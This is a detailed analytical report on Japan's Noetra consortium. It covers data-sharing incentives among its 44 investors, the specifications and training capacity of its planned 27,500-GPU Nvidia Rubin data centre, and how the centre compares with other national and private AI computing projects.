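If Nvidia's deliveries to Japan stopped in 2029, a factory with a copy of Noetra's weights and a working computer could keep using the model without interruption. Under NEDO's outline, Noetra is to release the weights within Japan while the programme is still running, so many companies should have copies by then. The data centre could also continue training, probably for some years, though at a gradually falling rate. This answers Tamba's fear of a sudden shutdown fairly well.

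But an open foreign model would protect the factory just as well. Noetra is supposed to add the ability to keep making better models, and a long interruption in the supply of chips would gradually weaken that ability. The reply therefore holds only for the models Japan already has. Those models would give Japan time, perhaps enough to bring a domestic chip into use, if someone had already been developing one.

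How much time depends on choices that Noetra can still make at fairly low cost. It could write training code that engineers can move to other chips, and test every model it releases on at least one non-Nvidia processor. The L1000 would be an obvious candidate if it arrives in 2027, since factories will mostly run models rather than train them.

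## The view that management and shared data will decide the outcome

Shinya Kato, who studies Japan's AI infrastructure market for IDC, thinks the argument about foreign chips is mostly irrelevant. On 7 August 2026, three weeks after the launch, Kato wrote that those who praised an all-Japanese achievement and those who complained about a single supplier were both ignoring the harder question of whether 44 investors can produce one model that people use.

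Kato isn't worried about technical skill, because some of the few people in Japan who have built a foundation model from scratch lead the project. Kato sees two risks, both from the investors. The project only works if they supply field data, but each company treats its data as confidential and as part of its competitive advantage. A company that does share its data may want something in return, such as a model tuned to its own products. Kato warns that if Noetra tried to please everyone, it could end up with a model that is "optimal for no one".

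Kato argues from incentives here and doesn't name any investor that has refused to share data. But the supporters' best reason for training a Japanese model from scratch was that manufacturers might contribute records they would never send abroad. If they won't send them to Noetra either, most of that reason disappears. Kato is less convincing in setting the supply question aside, since good management would help Noetra little if its chips failed to arrive in 2027.

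### Why rivals hesitate

DMG Mori and Okuma both make computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, and both have invested in Noetra. If Noetra wanted its model to choose cutting speeds for titanium parts, the most useful training data would be records of tool wear, vibration and rejected parts from thousands of past jobs. If DMG Mori had better records than Okuma, sharing them would improve a model that Okuma could build into its own machines, and DMG Mori would get less useful data in return. DMG Mori would therefore have less reason than Okuma to share first.

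NEDO expects the weights to be released within Japan during the programme, which makes this worse because a company that contributed nothing could still use the model. Asia Times suggests that access to the technology should be a powerful incentive to take part, particularly for companies facing Chinese competition. But if companies will get access anyway, it gives them little reason to contribute data, even though it is a good reason to want Noetra to succeed.

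Sharing data is also hard to reverse. DMG Mori could ask for its files back, but engineers have no reliable way to remove what a model has learned from them other than retraining it. DMG Mori also may not have the right to share some records, because they were made while a machine was working on a customer's confidential part.

German machine-tool makers including Grob, Chiron, Heller and Trumpf have agreed to exchange engineering and machine data for an industrial foundation model that Siemens is developing, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Groundbreaking Data Alliance* (2025). Siemens wants to use the data to write machining programs automatically and to predict when a particular machine will need maintenance. Siemens sells control systems to these companies and doesn't compete with them in machine tools, which probably made it easier to trust.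 The agreement is evidence that rival manufacturers will join such an alliance, but it is unclear how much data they will share.

### Ways to share less

One solution is for companies to pool data only from the ordinary part of their work. Toshikazu Okuya, a senior official at METI, gave the example of submarine welding at a conference on 15 September 2026. A shipyard could never release that data, but a robot has to learn ordinary welding first. Companies could pool recordings of ordinary welding to improve the shared model, and the shipyard could then train its own copy on its secret data. The example is plausible because Kawasaki Heavy Industries, a Noetra investor, builds submarines.

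Okuya said that companies had been very conservative about data until less than two years ago but were now willing to discuss what they could share. Okuya's ministry is promoting the project, but Sano, the technology chief of the robot company Telexistence, took a similar position on the same panel. Sano was willing to share basic movements such as gripping and carrying, but not whatever gives Telexistence its edge.

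This is the most practical compromise on offer, but ordinary welding is also what a developer in California or Shenzhen could most easily record without Japan's help. The more strictly companies withhold what is special about their work, the less Noetra's training data will differ from everyone else's.

Companies could go further if they had ways to contribute sensitive records without exposing them. Several exist, but none yet does the whole job.

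**Access controls** keep the raw data in one protected place and limit who can open it. NEDO and METI gave an example of such a system in a briefing on 25 May 2026 for a separate robot-model scheme. Private lines connect the collection sites to a data store, firewalls block all unapproved traffic, and engineers check foreign-made robots for hidden radio transmitters. Owners repair these robots themselves or scrap them. This protects well against outsiders, but Noetra also has to consider insiders, because many of its engineers are on loan from the investors and will eventually return to them.

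**Training at the owner's site** keeps the records at the factory. Noetra would send the model to each factory, which would train it on local data and send back only the changes to the model's weights. Few factories have computers that could train a large model, and researchers have shown that the weight changes can sometimes reveal the training data. A factory can avoid that leak by keeping its adapted copy to itself, but then the shared model would not improve from that factory's data.

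**Computing on encrypted data** has worked on a smaller problem. MCPC, a Japanese mobile-computing group, describes a trial that the phone company NTT Docomo and Japan Airlines began in November 2022 to find out where passengers lose time on the way to a flight. The companies combined phone locations with boarding records without revealing their data to each other, using encrypted counting, isolated hardware and a little random noise to hide individuals. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than producing the statistics in this trial, and noise that hides one company's records can also obscure the rare faults that make them valuable.

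Engineers generate **synthetic data** by computer. Daisuke Okanohara, who leads Noetra's model development, told the September conference that the technique works fairly well for images, video and sound, usually by varying real recordings. For touch and unfamiliar physical effects, researchers still don't know how to simulate the physics properly, so they need real measurements. Synthetic data based on a company's secret process might also reveal it.

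Japanese law also gives some protection to data that a company shares with a limited group, a legal category that METI (2020) covers in a guide for businesses. This protection is most useful when somebody copies or resells a dataset. Okuma would find it much harder to prove that a competitor's robot had improved because a model learned from Okuma's records.

NEDO evidently thinks confidential training still needs research. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, announced on 4 August that it had joined a NEDO-backed project to develop efficient training methods that protect confidential data. If that work succeeds, it could help Noetra more than another few thousand GPUs would.

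### What the investors have promised

So far the investors have promised money and people much more clearly than data. The robot maker Fanuc is typical. In *Investment in Noetra Corp* (2026), it says it invested to support Noetra's strategy and deepen its own understanding of physical AI, but it gives no amount and doesn't mention engineers or data.

Preferred Networks has committed more. Its *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) announces an investment, Okanohara's appointment and the loan of engineers from its language-model team, but no data. ABEJA has lent a data scientist, although it isn't among the 42 investors Noetra has named.

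OMRON (2026), which makes sensors and factory controls, comes closest to promising data. It announced that it was joining Noetra to strengthen industrial AI "by Integrating Field Data". This is a statement of purpose, not an agreement to deliver particular records by a particular date.

The four founders were no more specific in their launch statements, which Noetra published. SoftBank promised AI infrastructure and other resources, and NEC offered its expertise and technology. Honda wants to speed up practical use of the results, while Sony hopes to apply what it learns to entertainment and semiconductors. SoftBank and NEC praised the value of Japanese industrial data, but none of the four committed any of its own data. Companies rarely settle data terms in a press release, so this is only weak evidence that they will withhold it.

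Some investors also have other uses for their best data. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sakana AI, a Noetra shareholder, is building its own model with factories in mind. Sakana plans to release a small version in early 2027 and a larger one later. It might still help Noetra, but it will have to decide which model gets its best engineers and any factory data it can obtain.

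### Data from outside the 44

Noetra won't depend entirely on its shareholders for data. METI's GENIAC scheme pays companies to collect industrial data and put it into a form that AI can learn from. At a workshop the day after the launch, Okuya outlined a plan for GENIAC and the FRONTia Project to create new datasets on friction and touch, according to GENIAC (2026). Okanohara considers synthetic data weakest in these areas, so the plan is well aimed. Teams from 22 GENIAC companies then spent four hours exchanging ideas with FRONTia researchers.

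The other main source is the AI Robot Association (AIRoA), an industry body that is collecting robot data. Chiang reported in *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models* that NEDO is paying it to build a shared data platform. AIRoA's staff record robots under remote control and people working with hand-held devices that track the position of the hand. Recordings from the robot itself are best for teaching it a task, but they are expensive. Hand-held devices are cheap and work almost anywhere, though their recordings are less like what a robot does.

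AIRoA also plans to release a test version of its own robot model as open source around June 2027. A Noetra investor could try that model before deciding whether to trust Noetra with anything sensitive.

The state has set firmer rules for the companies it subsidises than any it has announced for Noetra's investors. NEDO's May briefing covered about ¥24 billion of grants for robot models. Companies that take the money must share their results with both AIRoA and the FRONTia Project, on terms agreed with METI and NEDO. Officials said these results could include recordings from real workplaces, lists of tasks that robots should take over, and reports on how well AIRoA's model performed. A company that uses a grant to build a new data-collection site must normally keep it open for three years after the project and let other developers use it on fair terms.

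Noetra's investors are in a different position, because they are putting money in. As of early December 2026, there are no known public rules on what data they must contribute, who at Noetra may see it, or what they get in return. METI has experience it could draw on. Its officials studied trust between companies in METI's *The Ouranos Ecosystem Trust Study Group Report* (2025), and it supports a project by the publishing platform note that pays publishers when AI systems use their articles. METI's *メディアの高品質な知識資産を活用したRAGデータベースの構築* describes the project's standard contract and how it counts the times an AI system consults each source. The contract might suit factories, but the counting wouldn't, because a model trained on millions of machine records doesn't look any of them up when it moves a robot arm.

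It is unclear how much public data Noetra needs. Matsushima, AIRoA's technology chief, guessed at the September conference that a general robot model might take several hundred thousand hours of recordings from real robots, plus about ten times as much from hand-held devices, but stressed that nobody knows the right figure. The 5,000 hours of manual factory work that Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc are recording would be a small part of that. Some older data may already be gone. Okuya asked companies to stop saving on storage by throwing away records before they knew what the records were worth.

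Public data therefore reduces Kato's first risk but does not remove it. Noetra could probably train a general robot model on the data that GENIAC and AIRoA collect, but Japanese factories would still have to supply their own specialised knowledge.

### Who runs Noetra

Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's chief executive, previously led work on Sarashina, a family of Japanese language models from SoftBank's AI subsidiary. Okanohara directs research and development. The seconded engineers include Daisuke Tanaka, who leads development of PLaMo, Preferred Networks' family of models. Noetra planned a development team of about 100 for the first year.

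PLaMo is good evidence that the team can train a large model. With GENIAC's support, a Preferred Networks subsidiary built a version with 100 billion weights from scratch in fiscal 2023 and 2024, and tested the early training of one ten times larger. The 100-billion-weight version scored higher on Jaster, a standard test of Japanese, than the GPT, Claude and Llama models in the comparison, according to NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*. A language test is weak evidence of skill at handling machine parts, but Preferred Networks also has some experience with machines, including a mobile robot called Kachaka and control systems for oil refineries. Kato's view that the technical side is sound seems fair by Japanese standards, but it is much less certain that the team can match the best foreign laboratories.

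Both leaders have other loyalties. Stan wrote that Tamba had left SoftBank, but 中财网's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), published the same day, describes Tamba as a current SoftBank executive, as did Asia Times a few weeks earlier. If that is right, the person who has to settle disputes between 44 investors also works for one of the largest. Okanohara still runs Preferred Networks, which has its own models to sell and has agreed to develop AI with Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, neither of which is a named investor in Noetra. Okanohara is also a technical director in AIST's Exploratory Track, which should help new research reach Noetra quickly but leaves less time to run Noetra's development.

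Asia Times would have been sceptical of "another Japanese industry-bureaucracy combine" if Japan had no other AI developers, but it was encouraged by the presence of Sakana and Preferred Networks. Both are investors in Noetra, which gives it talent that such consortia can lack but also adds two more shareholders with their own models to protect.

Kato's second risk, a model pulled in 44 directions, is real but easier to manage than the first. A foundation model is supposed to be general, and Okuma and Honda can each adapt it afterwards. The companies could still clash over what comes first. A carmaker needs a model that reacts quickly on a small computer, while a bank would prefer a large one that reads long contracts, and the same engineers can't work on both at once. NEDO's yearly stage gates help somewhat, because Noetra's managers can tell an impatient shareholder that outside experts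 will judge the result.

Kato suggests watching what Noetra leaves out of its first model, which it will start developing in fiscal 2026. A narrow, well-finished model would be a good sign, and one with something for every shareholder would be a bad one. But that model will deal with language and reasoning, for which factory records matter fairly little. The first serious test of the investors' willingness to share data will come when Noetra trains the image, video and sound model it plans for fiscal 2028.

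## What the hardware is and what it could train

The data centre limits how large a model Noetra can train there and how many attempts it can make, however much data the investors share. As of December 2026 nobody has assembled the machine, so any estimate of its performance relies on Nvidia's specifications for the parts.

### Inside one rack

Training is mostly matrix multiplication, in which a GPU multiplies rows of numbers by the model's weights and adds up the results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, a Rubin GPU combines two pieces of silicon, which TSMC makes on its 3-nanometre process, in one package with 336 billion transistors in total.

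The chip's speed depends on how many bits each number uses. The FP16 and BF16 formats use 16 bits, FP8 uses eight, and Nvidia's NVFP4 uses four. Using fewer bits makes numbers faster to multiply and move, but rounds them more coarsely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so NVFP4 gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor. Developers also usually keep the training steps most sensitive to rounding in 16 or 32 bits.

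NVIDIA lists these speeds for the GPU and the rack. The last column is the GPU figure multiplied by 27,500. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

| Number format | One GPU (petaflops) | One rack (petaflops) | 27,500 GPUs (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, training | 35 | 2,520 | 963 |
| FP8 | 17.5 | 1,260 | 481 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 4 | 288 | 110 |
| FP32 | 0.13 | 9.4 | 3.6 |

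Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops per GPU, but that is the speed for running a finished model in NVFP4. It is also a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. The NVFP4 training, FP8 and 16-bit speeds in the table are "dense", which means they exclude skipped multiplications, and are the right ones for estimating training time.

On most earlier chips, halving the number of bits from 16 to eight doubled the speed. On Rubin it makes the chip 4.4 times as fast, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If Noetra's engineers couldn't train a model reliably in FP8 and had to use BF16 instead, they would lose more than three-quarters of the machine's peak speed.

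Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, fast memory stacked next to the processor, and can read it at 19.2 terabytes a second. The chip has to do about 900 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy at 17.5 petaflops. Training can often reach that ratio because the GPU uses each weight on thousands of pieces of data at once. Generating an answer one word at a time usually involves far fewer operations per byte, so memory speed matters more.

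Even a GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory has far too little to train a very large model on its own. With a common training method, each weight needs about 16 bytes, which hold the weight itself, the correction the system is about to make to it, and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 of the 20.7 terabytes in a whole rack, or the memory of 56 GPUs, not counting intermediate results.

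So the model has to be split across the GPUs, which exchange partial results many times in each training step. The rack holds its 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, and Nvidia's NVLink switches let each GPU send data to any other at up to 3 terabytes a second. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical guide to the rack, lists mixture-of-experts models among those that benefit most from these connections. These models contain many specialised blocks, called experts, and send each piece of data through only a few of them. Because the experts sit on different GPUs, data constantly has to move between GPUs.

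Nvidia has lowered some of these figures since it presented the rack in January. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gave about 22 terabytes a second for each GPU's memory and 260 for NVLink across the rack. Nvidia now lists 19.2 and 216, or 13 and 17 per cent less. The NVFP4 speeds haven't changed, so it is a little harder to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data. Nvidia could revise the figures again before Noetra's racks ship.

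### Between the racks

Outside the rack, each GPU has 0.45 terabytes a second of network bandwidth, counting both directions, or about a seventh of what NVLink provides. Engineers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack. Typically, each rack or small group of racks has its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. After each step, the groups average their corrections over the network so the copies stay identical.

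Every GPU has to wait for the slowest transfer before starting the next step. On an ordinary Ethernet network, all the packets in one transfer usually follow the same route, so two large transfers can share a crowded cable while another is empty. Spectrum-X spreads the packets over many routes, puts them back in order on arrival, and slows the senders when a queue builds up.

The network will also be large. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a repost of Nvidia's technical description, says each GPU has a 1.6-terabit-a-second connection through a ConnectX-9 network card. The newest Spectrum switch handles 102.4 terabits a second, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, which is enough for 64 GPUs at that speed. If Noetra uses that model, connecting its 27,500 GPUs would fill about 430 switches, and linking those switches to each other would take additional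 capacity.

Each tray also has a BlueField-4 processor, which combines a 64-core CPU with its own network card. It fetches training data from storage, encrypts traffic and enforces rules on which users can access which files. Because it runs separately from the main CPUs, it can keep enforcing those rules even if someone has tampered with the main CPUs' software. Once someone has set the rules, this could help Noetra keep its investors' records separate.

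### Where 140 megawatts would go

The announced numbers don't quite fit together. Shared among 382 racks, 140 megawatts comes to 366 kilowatts per rack, or 5.1 kilowatts per GPU.

Nvidia's specifications say a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, but they don't give a power rating for the rack. The site figure works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts per rack, which apparently includes a share of the power for the site's other equipment. Noetra's plan allows about twice as much power per GPU. At 2.5 kilowatts each, its 27,500 GPUs would need only 69 megawatts, and 140 megawatts could supply 56,000.

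Part of the gap may come from Nvidia's assumptions. Its figure is for a large site that uses the DSX design with a feature called MaxLPS, and a more cautious operator would install fewer GPUs. An operator also needs enough power for times when many racks peak together. If each rack could draw 230 kilowatts, well above Nvidia's average, the 382 racks would need 88 megawatts, leaving 52 megawatts for everything else.

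Cooling is unlikely to need all of that. The racks are fully liquid-cooled, and the water can enter at 45°C. Outdoor air in Japan is cooler than that even in summer, so fans and pumps could remove most of the heat without energy-intensive chillers. Storage, network switches and ordinary servers for preparing data also need electricity, and transformers lose some when they lower the voltage. If all this added 30 per cent to the racks' 88 megawatts, the total would be about 114 megawatts, well short of 140.

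The rest is probably reserve or room to grow. Nvidia said in July that the data centre would support trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands", which Tom's Hardware read as suggesting a gradual build-up. A site with spare power could take more racks later without a new grid connection. But neither Nvidia nor Noetra has announced a second order or explained whether the 140 megawatts covers the computers alone or the whole site.

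The power and cooling layout in the DSX design matters because older server rooms can't take these racks without changes. 강 (2026) reports in *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다* that Naver Cloud, a South Korean company preparing for the same equipment, is redesigning its server rooms because each rack draws so much power. It will make direct liquid cooling standard in new rooms from 2027. According to the headline, 1,008 GPUs, or 14 racks, will fit in 45 pyeong, about 150 square metres. At that density, Noetra's racks would occupy about 4,100 square metres, a little over half a football pitch.

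### The comparison with ABCI 3.0

Japan's leading public AI computer today is ABCI 3.0, which AIST runs in Kashiwa, near Tokyo. IDC reports that the new data centre's theoretical FP8 performance will be at least 30 times greater.

*ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa et al., 2024) lists 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs for the older machine and a peak of 6.22 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The paper gives no FP8 figure, but the H200 runs FP8 at twice its 16-bit speed, so the peak should be about 12.4 exaflops. Noetra's 481 exaflops would be 39 times that. The claim therefore holds, and would still hold with only about 21,300 GPUs installed.

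The comparison also uses FP8, a number format in which Rubin's advantage is larger. In 16-bit arithmetic the ratio is 110 to 6.22, or about 18. Noetra would have 4.5 times as many GPUs as ABCI 3.0, and each would be 8.6 times faster in FP8 but only about four times faster in 16-bit formats.

ABCI 3.0 groups its GPUs in eights and gives each GPU a 200-gigabit network link, an eighth of the speed planned for Noetra's. Its site has 6 megawatts of electrical capacity, or about one kilowatt per GPU. The new data centre would have 23 times the power supply and 39 times the FP8 speed, a fairly modest gain in efficiency for chips two generations newer. If the racks need only half the 140 megawatts, its speed per megawatt would be twice as high as that.

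### How long one training run would take

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the same as weights, and the active ones are those the model uses on each token. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or a patch of an image. The six comes from adding two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) to about four when the system calculates how to correct the weight. *Scaling Laws as Governance Clocks* traces the rule to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues.

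A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. For one with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, the rule gives

6 × 10¹² × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the same rule, training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly 400 times fewer.

GPUs never sustain their peak speed, because they wait for memory, for the network and for engineers to replace broken parts. At an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, Noetra's 27,500 GPUs would average

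27,500 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations a second in FP8.

The run would take about 9.6 days, or 42 days in BF16. On ABCI 3.0, with the same utilisation and FP8, it would take a little over a year.

Few developers would now build a dense model of that size. In a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, perhaps 100 billion would be active on any token, which would cut the arithmetic to a tenth. Nvidia's marketing uses a much larger example, with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens. Nvidia doesn't say what share of the parameters is active, so the last row of this table assumes 5 per cent.

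| Model | Operations | Days in FP8 | Days in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 | 42 |
| Mixture of experts, 100 billion of 1 trillion active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Mixture of experts, 500 billion of 10 trillion active, 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 105 |

The times for mixture-of-experts models are optimistic, because moving data between experts usually lowers utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation every time in the table would fall by a quarter, and at 15 per cent it would double. Either way, the finished data centre could train a trillion-parameter model in weeks. A quarter of it could train even the dense trillion-parameter model in about 38 days in FP8, so Nvidia's phrase "as the AI factory expands" is more cautious than it needs to be.

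### Set beside the Claude models

Until recently it was hard to judge whether 10²⁶ operations was a lot, because the leading developers kept their own figures secret. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN.

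At 30 per cent utilisation, Noetra's machine would perform 10²⁶ operations in eight days in FP8 or 35 days in BF16. Counting only the number of operations, it could repeat the training of most of the 2026 Claude models in at most about a month each.

The strongest models may be exceptions. Nesov thinks that Fable and Mythos probably used more, and guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger successor that Anthropic would start training in 2027, both in BF16. Training the larger model would occupy Noetra's whole machine for about 17 months in BF16, or four months in FP8. These are a forum commenter's estimates, but they suggest that the data centre could train the typical leading model of 2026 comfortably and the largest of 2027 only slowly.

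IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms, and that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, Noetra would probably produce a weaker model than Claude with the same 10²⁶ operations. This makes Noetra's researchers more important and its exact number of GPUs less important.

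It also makes the size of the order harder to explain by one training run. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days in FP8, Noetra would need about 2,450 GPUs, or 34 racks. Even in BF16, it would need fewer than 11,000. The case for ordering 27,500 GPUs depends on other work not included in this calculation.

### Experiments, video and daily use

Before the final run, developers train many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and some large runs go wrong and have to restart from a saved copy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how a laboratory divides its computing among such tasks as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow. In a full year at 30 per cent utilisation, Noetra's machine could do the arithmetic for 38 dense trillion-parameter runs in FP8, or about nine in BF16. If experiments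 and failures took four-fifths of that computing, the rest would be enough for seven or eight runs in FP8, or fewer than two in BF16.

Reinforcement learning follows the initial training. The model attempts tasks, and the system strengthens whatever worked. Memory speed limits how fast the model can generate these attempts, so the GPUs' utilisation may fall well below 30 per cent. For robots, the attempts often take place in a simulated factory or warehouse. Physics simulators mostly calculate in FP32, and a Rubin GPU's listed speed is 135 times lower in FP32 than in FP8. A programme that relied heavily on simulation could therefore keep the machine busy for months while using little of its headline speed.

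Video would add a great deal of data. Recordings totalling 3.3 million hours, in line with the guess by AIRoA's technology chief, would come to about 12 trillion tokens if the model examined four frames a second from one camera and turned each into 256 tokens. That is more than half the text in the dense example. At 30 frames a second, the total would be 91 trillion. A model with 100 billion active parameters could still process the larger amount in a little over four days in FP8, so the recordings themselves shouldn't be too much for the data centre to handle.

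The rule of six understates the computation that video requires, though, because it leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same sequence. This work grows faster than the length of the sequence, and a few minutes of video can contain more tokens than a long book. Using several cameras on one robot, or having the model generate video as well as interpret it, would increase the computation further.

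Finally, GPUs that are running models for users are unavailable for training, and Nvidia promises organisations across Japan access to the data centre. If half the GPUs were used this way, each training run would take twice as long. Noetra could avoid much of this by letting companies run the released weights on their own computers. Robots that have to react within milliseconds will usually need to run the models locally anyway.

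## Whether the data centre will be large enough and early enough

The Noetra data centre would be large for a government project but small beside the biggest private ones, and several other governments started earlier.

### Whether it is the first

The Next Web wrote that several countries might contest Nvidia's claim to have launched the world's first national AI infrastructure for physical AI, but named none. South Korea has the best case, and much of the evidence comes from Nvidia itself. On 31 October 2025, more than eight months before the Tokyo launch, Nvidia announced that it would supply over 260,000 GPUs to South Korea. Up to 50,000 were for the government's programme and another 50,000 were for the carmaker Hyundai to use in self-driving cars, factories and robots. Nvidia and Hyundai also planned to invest about $3 billion to support a government plan for a national physical AI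 cluster.

In SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing* from November 2025, managers called South Korea's move bold and conceded that the company's roughly 10,000 GPUs were few by American standards.

The table compares Noetra's plan with other state-backed projects. The foreign figures come from the sponsors' announcements, mostly from 2025, and projects that were unbuilt then may have changed since.

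| Project | Announced size | Date | Public share | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, Japan | 140 MW, 27,500 Rubin GPUs | Due June 2028 | State research commission | Models for robots and industry |
| Isambard-AI, UK | About 5 MW, 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | Open since July 2025 | All public | Academic research, AI safety |
| JUPITER, Germany, part-funded by the EU | About 24,000 GH200 chips | Opened September 2025 | All public | Climate and other science, AI models |
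| AI gigafactories, EU | Four or five sites, about 100,000 chips each | No sites chosen by the end of 2025 | Part public, part private | Very large AI models |
| Government GPU programme, South Korea | Up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs | In stages from 2025 | Public purchase, private operators | Korean models, research, industry |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW, with 200 MW first | First part due in 2026 | Built by G42, a state-linked company | General AI services |
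| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW | Over five years from 2025 | Owned by the sovereign wealth fund | General AI, robot simulation |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs at private providers | In stages from 2025 | State subsidises the users | Start-ups, research, Indian languages |
| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory, US | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Announced October 2025 | Federal, with Oracle and Nvidia | Science and energy research |

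Comparing these machines by chip count is misleading because their chips belong to different generations. JUPITER has nearly as many GPUs as Noetra plans to buy, but about a tenth of the speed in FP8. Solstice would have almost four times as many GPUs as Noetra but about the same FP8 speed, though it would be more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. By these measures, Noetra's machine would be one of the most powerful that any government has ordered.

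Whether this is the first "national AI infrastructure" depends on the definition. If the term means AI computing that a government pays for, Japan already had some in 2018, when AIST opened the original AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). If it means any state-backed project with robots among its aims, South Korea and Saudi Arabia announced theirs earlier.

The claim seems to hold for a single large computer that a national government commissions mainly to train general models for robots and machines, with weights that domestic companies can use. No known earlier announcement combines all of these features. But Japan is only the first to announce such a machine, and another country could still open one before June 2028. The phrase "for physical AI" also slightly overstates the project's focus. NEDO's aims for the project include stronger generative AI development, industrial competitiveness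 and the green transition, and Noetra's first model will handle language.

### Beside the largest private sites

Private companies have planned much larger data centres. The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1,200 megawatts in 2026 with about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, according to plans reported in 2025, which is nearly nine times Noetra's power and more than 14 times its number of GPUs. Meta planned a site of about 1,000 megawatts in Ohio for 2026, and Amazon planned one of 2,200 megawatts in Indiana, mostly for Anthropic.

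Noetra's newer chips would close part of the gap. At Nvidia's listed speeds, Abilene would be about four times as fast as Noetra's machine in FP8 and nine times as fast in 16-bit formats. But the leading laboratories will also have Rubin chips by mid-2028.

Even second-rank companies plan more than 140 megawatts. Pattanaik (2026) reports in *Nebius to build 310MW AI factory in Finland's Lappeenranta* that the cloud company Nebius expects to start using the $10 billion site in 2027. SoftBank Group (2026), the parent company of SoftBank, one of Noetra's founders, said it was developing 10 gigawatts of energy and AI infrastructure in the United States, about 70 times 140 megawatts. Some of these plans will shrink. News On Japan's *SoftBank Sees Red Over AI Data Centers* reported in November that SoftBank Group had lost ¥768 billion in six months, largely because of a review of its American data-centre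 plans.

A gap this wide would be a serious problem if Noetra were trying to sell the world's best chatbot, but it matters less for robots, at least so far, because the models that control them are small. A Stanford-led team trained OpenVLA, an open robot-control model from 2024, in 14 days on 64 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. Counting only arithmetic in 16-bit formats, Noetra's finished machine could do that work in about four minutes. But OpenVLA started from language and vision models that other people had already trained at much greater expense, and Noetra plans to train its own. A competitor with ten times the computing could pull ahead at that stage by trying more designs and finishing each one sooner.

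The 140 megawatts look ample if robot models are limited mainly by a lack of recordings, but barely enough if they improve mostly with the size of the general model underneath. When asked in August whether the GPU order was sufficient, SoftBank's managers repeated the number of GPUs without saying whether it was enough (*Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026*, 2026).

### Fourteen months to build

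Noetra plans to build the data centre in 14 months, from April 2027 to June 2028. That is fast for a new building in Japan, judging by the schedules of similar sites.

SoftBank broke ground on its data centre in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, on 15 April 2025, according to the company's *Laying the Foundation for the AI Era* (2025). The company aims to open it by March 2027. Data Center Dynamics reports a timeline of about two years for the first building of an NTT campus in Shiroi, east of Tokyo. A project in Kitakyushu, in the south-west, has a shorter planned schedule, with work starting in 2026 and the first 60 megawatts due in September 2027, according to Converge Digest. Converge Digest also reported that KDDI, a telecommunications company, bought part of the old Sharp display factory in Sakai in April 2025 and planned to open a data centre there by early 2026.

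| Site | First phase | Start | Planned opening | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra | 140 MW | April 2027 | June 2028 | 14 months |
| SoftBank, Tomakomai | 50 MW | April 2025 | By March 2027 | Up to 23 months |
| NTT, Shiroi | 24 MW | By April 2025 | April 2027 | About 24 months |
| Asia Pacific Land, Kitakyushu | 60 MW | 2026 | September 2027 | 9 to 20 months |
| KDDI, Sakai (existing factory) | One or more GB200 racks | April 2025 (purchase) | Early 2026 | Under a year |

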